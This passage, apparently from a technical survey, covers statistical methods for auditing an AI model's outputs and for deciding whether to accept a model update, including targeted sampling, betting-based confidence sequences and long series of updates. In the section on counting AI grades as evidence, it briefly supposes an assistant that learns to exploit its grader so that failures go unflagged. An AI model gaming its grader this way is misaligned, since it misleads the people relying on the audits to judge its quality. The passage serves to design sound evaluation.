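| Average political leaning of news articles (AllSides) | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Share of headlines that are misinformation (Misinfo) | 616 | 742 | 17% |

The competing method also targets its audits, using a cautious version of active inference that can move towards uniform auditing. The savings therefore don't show how much targeting contributes. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of targeting alone only in simulations, where one item in five was close to a coin toss and the rest were more predictable. Their learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform auditing to reach a width of 6 points, with everything else the same. A rule that used the true σ was hardly better.

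Auditing in proportion to $\bar J(1-\bar J)$, where $\bar J$ is the judges' average score, did about as well as uniform auditing. The variance formula predicts this for accurate judges, because $\bar J(1-\bar J)$ estimates σ² rather than σ. Auditing where the judges disagreed with one another did much worse than uniform auditing, so disagreement between judges evidently isn't a safe substitute for uncertainty about the human verdict.

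Even the 10.4% may be slightly too high. In this comparison, Gao and colleagues limited the bets under every rule as if some outputs had only a 5% chance of being audited. Uniform auditing gave every output a 20% chance, so larger bets would have been safe under that rule.

In the simulations, active inference was also compared directly with uniform auditing, using the same standard betting method for both. Active inference needed 734 labels to reach a width of 10 points, and uniform auditing needed 880. But when a single ordinary interval was computed at the end of each stream, the widths were almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.7 points.

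None of these tests involved rare failures. The quantities in the three real datasets all lay between 50% and 65%, so 30 labels contained plenty of both verdicts. At a failure rate of 5%, the first 30 audits would find one or two failures on average, and none about a fifth of the time. A company would need several hundred audits to learn much about where its grader goes wrong.

### Choosing from a pool

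A company with a stored set of outputs can pick any of them for the next audit. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study this setting for benchmarks. The evaluator wants to estimate a new model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions by asking as few of them as possible. The results of earlier models suggest how likely the new model is to get each question right.

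They compare the familiar bet on a corrected score with a likelihood-ratio bet, which starts from the predicted chance of success on each question. For each candidate accuracy, the likelihood-ratio bet finds the set of chances closest to the predictions that averages to that candidate. It then multiplies the wealth by the probability of the observed outcome under the original predictions, divided by its probability under the adjusted chances. If the predictions are correct, no valid bet makes wealth grow faster.

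Hsu and Shekhar propose choosing questions to maximise the expected growth of wealth against the two ends of the current interval. In their analysis, prediction errors and uneven selection can both slow the interval's narrowing. Prediction errors accumulate over time and matter more for the likelihood-ratio bet, which uses the predictions directly. Uneven selection matters more for bets on corrected scores, because a question with a very low chance of selection forces every bet to be small. They describe their bounds as loose and rely mainly on experiments for the comparison.

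In those experiments, with 500 simulated questions, betting on corrected scores needed many more questions with the growth rule's uneven selection than with uniform selection, even when the evaluator knew the true chance of success on every question. When the evaluator had to predict the chances, no selection rule was best in all five scenarios, and corrected scores with uniform selection were competitive in every one. The averages come from only 16 runs per scenario, and the paper is a preliminary version, so small differences between the rules don't mean much.

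*CELEUS* (2026) reports better results for targeting in a pool. It draws items without replacement. At each step, it adds up the known results of the items already checked and the predicted scores for the rest, then corrects the total using the newly checked item. The predicted scores and the selection rule use the probabilities of the model under test and the answers of a much smaller language model. Every remaining item keeps at least 40% of the chance it would have under uniform selection.

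The experiments covered three benchmarks with between 68,000 and 128,000 items, and stopped when the interval was 5 points wide. The method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method with uniform sampling and no predictions. Most of that saving remained without targeting, since a version of the new method that also sampled uniformly and ignored predictions needed 37% to 46% fewer labels than the standard one. This version drew items without replacement, but it checked only 4% to 7% of each pool, which is too little to explain such a large difference. It probably also bets differently from the standard method.

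In a separate comparison with uniform selection, the selection rule reduced the variance of each step's score by 27% on a sentiment benchmark, 20% on the knowledge test MMLU and 5% on news classification.

The same paper shows that an adaptive method without a suitable guarantee can produce intervals that miss the true value too often. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, keeps regrouping the items based on the results so far. In a simulation designed to test this, its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when it stopped, compared with 2.1% for the new method.

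### When targeting helps

Much of the disagreement between these studies is about how far a rule may depart from uniform auditing. The table gives the lowest audit probability each targeted rule allows, as a share of the uniform probability. The inverse of that share is how many times larger a single correction can be than under uniform auditing.

| Targeted rule | Lowest probability, relative to uniform | Largest correction, relative to uniform | Result compared with uniform |
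|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, tested by Sfyraki and Wang | 50% | 2 times | About the same |
| *CELEUS* | 40% | 2.5 times | Variance 5% to 27% lower |
| Gao and colleagues | 25% | 4 times | 10% fewer labels in simulations |
| Growth rule with predicted chances, Hsu and Shekhar | 5% | 20 times | No consistent gain |

A high floor doesn't guarantee a gain, but a very low one is risky. With a lower floor, ruling out rare failures also takes more audits. If all the failures fall among the answers that the company audits least, the number of clean audits it needs grows by the factor in the third column. Certifying a rate below 1% would then take about 600 audits with a floor at half the uniform rate and 6,000 with a floor at 5% of it, compared with 300 under uniform auditing.

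The quality of the uncertainty estimate matters just as much. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the learned estimate worked, but the judges' own uncertainty and disagreement did not. Even a perfect estimate helps little if σ is similar for most outputs. The company can check this beforehand by grouping past random audits by grade and confidence and comparing the failure rates. The possible reduction in the second term of the variance is Var(σ)/E[σ²]. In the example, this is 12% with the plain grader and 44% with the one that reports its confidence.

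Targeting can help more when the company has a pool of outputs. The company knows the pool's average predicted failure rate exactly, so the term Var(p(x)) disappears when it estimates the pool's own rate, and a better audit rule affects all the remaining variance. It can also return to an item it passed over once it can better tell which items are uncertain, whereas in a stream it has to decide on each output using its current estimate. To cover the assistant's general failure rate as well, the method in *CELEUS* would add a margin of 1.5 points on each side for a pool of 10,000 answers, however many the company audited.

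### When the policy changes

An uncertainty model trained on earlier outputs reflects where an earlier version of the assistant failed. Suppose the company has adopted the best rule from the example, and an update then causes new failures that the grader confidently passes. Failures among confident passes rise from 0.5% to 3% of all answers, raising the total failure rate to 7.5%. The grades look the same as before, so the audit probabilities don't change.

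| | Variance before the update | Variance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform auditing | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| In proportion to the old σ | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| In proportion to the old u, without mixing | 0.31 | 1.59 |

The rule that was best for the old version is now slightly worse than uniform auditing, and the unmixed rule has three times the variance. The estimates are still right on average, but the interval becomes less precise just when the assistant has got worse.

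The old rule also makes the change harder to learn about. Out of every 1,000 answers, the experts would find about two failures that the grader had confidently passed, compared with three under uniform auditing. If the uncertainty model weights all past data equally, as Gao and colleagues' does, data from the old version continues to dominate it. With 10,000 answers from before the update and 1,000 from after it, only an eleventh of the data describes the current assistant.

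In Hsu and Shekhar's scenarios, the earlier models answered 26% of the questions correctly on average. The intervals took longer to narrow when the new model's accuracy was very different from theirs or when different questions were hard for it. The delay was smaller for bets on corrected scores than for likelihood-ratio bets.

A signal computed from each new output, such as whether a second model gives the same answer, doesn't depend on old audits in this way, but it can still miss errors that both models make.

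Returning to uniform auditing whenever a new checkpoint goes live is a sensible precaution. The company can then learn a new rule from that checkpoint's audits, keeping every audit probability to at least half the uniform rate. If a checkpoint lasts for only a few hundred audits, uniform auditing throughout is better, because there will be little time left to benefit from the new rule.

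## How should audits be placed when an update must be accepted or rejected?

Before a company deploys a new checkpoint, it can have the old and new versions answer the same customer questions. It then only needs to know how much the failure rate changes, and many of the answers provide no information about that.

### Auditing only where the versions differ

Each prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average score over all prompts, Δ, is the change in the success rate. If the two versions give the same answer, the score is 0 however an expert would grade that answer, so there is no reason to audit the prompt.

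Suppose the two versions' answers differ on 10% of prompts, and the company wants to know Δ to within 1 percentage point. Δ is a tenth of the average outcome among the prompts where the answers differ, so estimating that average to within 10 points is enough. If a share ρ of the answers differ and the tolerance is ε, the number of audits needed on those prompts is proportional to (ρ/ε)². Auditing across all prompts would require a number proportional to ρ/ε², which is ten times as many in this example.

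*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proves that no valid method can improve on the (ρ/ε)² rate, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. It also gives a method for deciding whether an update raises the average loss, such as the failure rate, by more than a tolerance. The method runs both versions on live traffic and builds a confidence sequence for the share of answers that differ. If the sequence's upper bound falls below the tolerance, the company can accept the update without any audits. Otherwise, it audits a random sample of the differing answers. In replays with a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the updates that were safe to accept needed no labels. When the versions differed too often for that, the method needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling ignored disagreement.

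Most of those updates were retrained or compressed classifiers, which rarely disagree with their predecessors. Two versions of an assistant that writes whole paragraphs will almost never produce identical text. The company can compare only the part that determines the verdict, such as the amount owed, but if the verdict also depends on the wording, almost every prompt may need an audit. Balachandran's guarantees don't cover open-ended text graded by a judge.

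Two versions that give identical answers can still perform differently if the assistant answers only when it is confident and passes other questions to staff, because the versions may be confident about different questions. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) ran 108 comparisons of classifiers. Labels on the items where the classifiers disagreed were enough to decide every comparison based on accuracy, but none based on a measure that gives more weight to confident errors.

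### A decision with three outcomes

Zhou and colleagues developed a method called SOLD (Sequential Decisions with Optimal Labelling Designs) for a fixed pool of prompts. An update is improved if Δ is above ε, worsened if it is below −ε, and negligible otherwise. Four gamblers bet on the same audits, each against one hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Decision if the gambler rejects it |
|---|---|
| Δ ≤ ε | Improved |
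| Δ ≥ −ε | Worsened |
| Δ ≥ ε | Negligible, if Δ ≤ −ε is also rejected |
| Δ ≤ −ε | Negligible, if Δ ≥ ε is also rejected |

A gambler rejects its hypothesis when its wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 for an error level of 5%. This threshold is enough for all four tests because at most two of them can cause a wrong decision. If the update is negligible, the company errs only by declaring it improved or worsened, so one of the first two gamblers must have rejected a true hypothesis. If the update is an improvement, the company errs by declaring it worsened or negligible, which requires rejecting Δ ≥ −ε or Δ ≥ ε, both of which are true. The same reasoning applies to a worsened update. By Ville's inequality, each of the two possible errors has a probability of at most α/2.

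The company audits one prompt at a time and stops as soon as it reaches a decision, though it may also stop earlier without deciding. If it has audited every prompt on which the answers differ, it knows Δ and can decide from that. SOLD draws prompts with replacement, but a prompt that is drawn again keeps its verdict and needs no new audit.

### Every bet must survive the worst verdict

Before any audits, the grader estimates for each prompt the probability that only the new version is right and the probability that only the old one is. The first minus the second is the predicted outcome m(x). Write μ for the average prediction over the pool, which the company knows exactly, and r(x) for the chance of drawing prompt x relative to a uniform draw. An audit with outcome Y gives the corrected score

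$$Z=\mu+\frac{Y-m(x)}{r(x)}$$

A bet of λ that Δ exceeds ε multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Z − ε), which must never be negative. Where the answers differ, the outcome could always turn out to be −1, however sure the grader is. It can therefore fall below the prediction by as much as h(x) = m(x) + 1, which Zhou and colleagues call the downside. Putting this worst case into the multiplier and solving for r(x) gives

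$$r(x)\ \ge\ t\,h(x),\qquad t=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda(\mu-\varepsilon)}$$

The company must draw each prompt at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. Since t rises with λ, a larger bet requires more frequent draws of every prompt whose outcome could fall below the prediction.

Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance of an estimate, does not account for this requirement. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two prompts on which the versions differ. For the confident prompt, the grader gives a probability of 0.99 that only the new version is right and 0.005 to each of the other two outcomes, so the standard deviation is 0.157 and the downside is 1.985. For the uncertain prompt, the grader gives each version a 0.4 probability of being the only one that is right, so the standard deviation is 0.894 and the downside is 1. Neyman allocation draws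 the confident prompt about a sixth as often as the uncertain one, although its downside is twice as large. The limit on the bet depends on the downside divided by the standard deviation, which is 12.6 for the confident prompt and 1.1 for the uncertain one. The confident prompt therefore restricts the bet about eleven times as much, because of a verdict that the grader gives a 0.5% chance.

To see what this costs, suppose that each kind of prompt makes up 10% of a pool, the versions agree on the rest, and the grader's probabilities are correct. The update then raises the success rate by 9.85 points. With a tolerance of 5 points and a threshold of 40, the best constant bets give these approximate figures:

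| How the company draws prompts | Share of draws on confident prompts | Largest safe bet | Draws to declare an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation | 15% | 0.8 | 117 |
| Equally among prompts that differ | 50% | 2.9 | 55 |
| For the fastest growth of wealth | 44% | 2.5 | 54 |

Neyman allocation needs more than twice as many draws as the best design. Drawing equally is almost as good as the best design here and takes no optimisation.

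The requirement applies in only one direction. If the grader is almost sure that only the old version is right, the prediction is near −1 and the downside is near zero, because a surprise could only raise the score. A company betting on improvement therefore hardly needs to audit that prompt. If it is betting that the update made things worse, it hardly needs to audit prompts where the grader is almost sure that only the new version is right. The best placement of audits thus depends on which decision the company is likely to reach, so SOLD chooses its design according to its current estimate of Δ.

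### The fastest design and its limit

The design in the last row of the table maximises the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. Hsu and Shekhar use the same criterion in their growth rule and compute the design numerically at each step. Zhou and colleagues derive its form, in which some prompts have exactly the minimum chance of being drawn, t·h(x). The design raises the chance for the other prompts until a small further increase would speed up growth equally for each of them.

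The true outcomes are unknown, so SOLD starts from the grader's probabilities and replaces them with verdicts as they arrive. It also mixes in uniform draws among the prompts that differ, with a weight of 25% at the first draw and 2.5% at the hundredth, in case the grader assigns a high probability to a wrong outcome.

If G is the growth rate under the best design, a test needs on average at least about

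$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{G}$$

draws, and SOLD's average approaches this bound as α tends to zero. The bound covers tests that bet on the corrected score, draw with replacement, and almost always detect a real improvement. It doesn't rule out a better method that uses the verdicts in some other way. It also counts draws, whereas the company pays only for new audits, and SOLD is proved to reach it only if the company doesn't recalibrate the grader along the way.

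For a negligible update, two gamblers who bet in opposite directions must both succeed, and there may be no single design that suits both. SOLD can then choose at random between two designs at each step. In one small example, randomizing took 17% fewer draws than the best single design.

### How many labels SOLD saves

Zhou and colleagues simulated pools of 3,000 prompts with a tolerance of 5 points. They also replayed real model updates on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average number of labels each method needed, relative to SOLD.

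| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws, corrected with the grader | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman allocation, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform draws without the grader | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Balachandran's method | 2.88 | 6.65 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

The hardest simulated case was an improvement of 7 points, only 2 above the tolerance, where the two versions answered every prompt differently. SOLD needed 1,535 labels with an 84.1% accurate grader and 518 with a 99.9% accurate one. Neyman allocation got worse as the grader improved, needing 1,426 labels at 93.3% accuracy and 2,743, over 90% of the pool, at 99.9%. A more accurate grader is more often confident, so Neyman allocation samples more prompts too rarely, and all the bets must shrink. When the versions gave the same answer on 85% of prompts, SOLD needed 23 to 159 labels.

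No method made a wrong decision in the main simulations. When the change exactly equalled the tolerance, SOLD erred in only 1 of 5,000 runs. This is a weak test of the error bound, however, because in most of those runs SOLD labelled every differing prompt, which gave the answer directly.

The second real dataset, EVOUNA, contains answers from five question-answering systems, which people had marked as right or wrong. SOLD, with or without recalibrating the grader, needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 cases. The four other designs that used the grader needed 1.28 to 2.75 times as many on average. The savings were smaller for real improvements because these exceeded the tolerance by at most 2.4 points. In those cases, even labelling everything took only about twice as many labels as SOLD.

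A company may save less than these tests suggest. The graders for EVOUNA saw reference answers, which a company doesn't have for new customer questions. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 graded updates of much weaker models, such as Llama 2. In the simulations with the 84.1% accurate grader, correcting uniform draws took only 4% more labels than SOLD. A miscalibrated grader can also erase SOLD's advantage. When the grader was badly overconfident, SOLD needed nearly twice as many labels without recalibration as with it.

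Choosing which inputs to audit matters first, and a grader can then reduce the number of audits further. Balachandran reports results for 29 harmless updates whose versions differed on 1% to 20% of inputs. Auditing only the inputs where the versions differed took a median of 70 labels, while a prediction-powered method took 2,845. This gap doesn't show that graders are unhelpful, because the prediction-powered method spread its labels over all inputs, including those where the versions agreed.

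### Counting the grades as evidence

With corrected scores, a bad grader increases the number of audits needed but doesn't make a decision invalid. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives up that protection to reduce the number of audits. Its method decides between two possible values of a proportion, such as a failure rate of 10% or 20%. Each item can go to an AI, to a human, or to the AI first and then to a human if the AI's report leaves enough doubt. For each result, the method calculates how much more likely it is under one rate than under the other. It multiplies these ratios together and stops when the evidence is strong enough.

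If an AI grader catches 80% of failures and passes 80% of successes, it flags 26% of answers when the failure rate is 10% and 32% when the rate is 20%. Each flag therefore multiplies the evidence for a 20% rate over a 10% rate by 32/26, or about 1.23, even if no human checks it. In a simulation with these numbers, where a human label cost ten times as much as an AI report, combining the two cost 1,093 units, compared with 1,718 for humans alone and 2,021 for the AI alone. When a human label cost only twice as much, combining them saved nothing.

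The calculation is valid only if the AI grader's error rates are known. Suppose the assistant really fails on 20% of answers but has learned to exploit the grader, which now catches half of the failures instead of 80% and still wrongly flags 20% of good answers. The grader flags 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 26% of answers, the same share as expected at a failure rate of 10% under the original error rates. Ham and colleagues show how to estimate the error rates from a pilot sample that humans have also labelled, with stricter stopping thresholds to allow for the uncertainty. But the pilot must use the same grader and the same kind of items, so it can become out of date if the assistant keeps training.

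### A long series of updates

A company that accepts every update with a negligible drop in success rate can end up with a much worse assistant. If ten updates in a row each lower the success rate by 0.8 points and the tolerance is 1 point, all ten decisions can be correct while the failure rate rises from 5% to 13%. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep when each new drug in a series is slightly worse than the last but still passes as no worse within a margin. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that simple approval rules for model updates often had the same effect.

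Losses within the tolerance still add up over successive updates, even when the company controls the error level. Balachandran divides the error level among successive updates, as a company can among checkpoints, and writes that this rules out bio-creep. But the division only keeps small the total chance of accepting an update that loses more than the tolerance.

One remedy is to divide the tolerance as well. If the company can accept a total loss of 2 points over ten updates, each update gets 0.2 points. By the (ρ/ε)² rule, that takes 25 times as many audits per update as a tolerance of 1 point. It usually takes fewer audits to keep the 1-point tolerance for each update and also compare each new version with a fixed early version, allowing a total loss of 2 points. Suppose the new version differs from its predecessor on 10% of prompts and from the early version on 30%. The extra comparison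 takes about 2.25 times as many audits as the comparison with the predecessor.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) recommends a similar long-range check for agents that repeatedly update themselves, in which the agent is occasionally re-evaluated with a larger time budget. The paper proves that every accepted update can raise the agent's score on tasks with a time limit while its score without the limit falls.

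The company could instead accept only updates that it can show to be improvements. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) does this for agents that rewrite their own prompts. It tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets on the new version, using only problems that exactly one version gets right. Each win for the new version multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the agent adopts the change if the wealth reaches 20. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score on 40 test problems, accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of them brought no gain on fresh problems, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. The betting rule accepted almost no changes in these runs. However, it would also reject a neutral update that the company wanted for another reason, such as lower cost.

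ZayxShawn's 5% applies to each decision separately. To cover the whole series, the company can divide the 5% among the updates, giving the kth update α/(k(k + 1)), as for checkpoints. For SOLD, this raises the threshold from 40 for a single update to 4,400 for the tenth, which takes about 2.3 times as many draws.

A less strict alternative is to limit the expected share of accepted updates that are harmful. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) do this in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* with a budget that allows larger error levels after more acceptances. In their tests on self-modifying agents, 45.6% of accepted updates brought no real improvement when every update with a higher score was accepted, compared with 2.8% under their method. The average largest drop in performance fell from 5.0 points to 0.05. The guarantee assumes that reusing test items inflates the scores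 by no more than an allowance chosen in advance. It also allows small losses, which can add up.

An update can raise the average success rate while harming particular customers. If it fixes 60 prompts in a pool of 1,000 and breaks 50 others, the success rate rises by 1 percentage point. *SAGE* (2026) therefore counts a newly broken item more heavily than a newly fixed one when deciding whether to keep an agent's change. Balachandran's method can produce separate verdicts for known groups, such as customers in each region, by dividing the error level among the groups.

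Testing successive versions on the same pool requires fewer new expert judgments if the experts judge each version's answer separately, because their verdicts on the current version can be reused in the next comparison. However, as with any reused prompt set, the company also needs comparisons on new customer questions.
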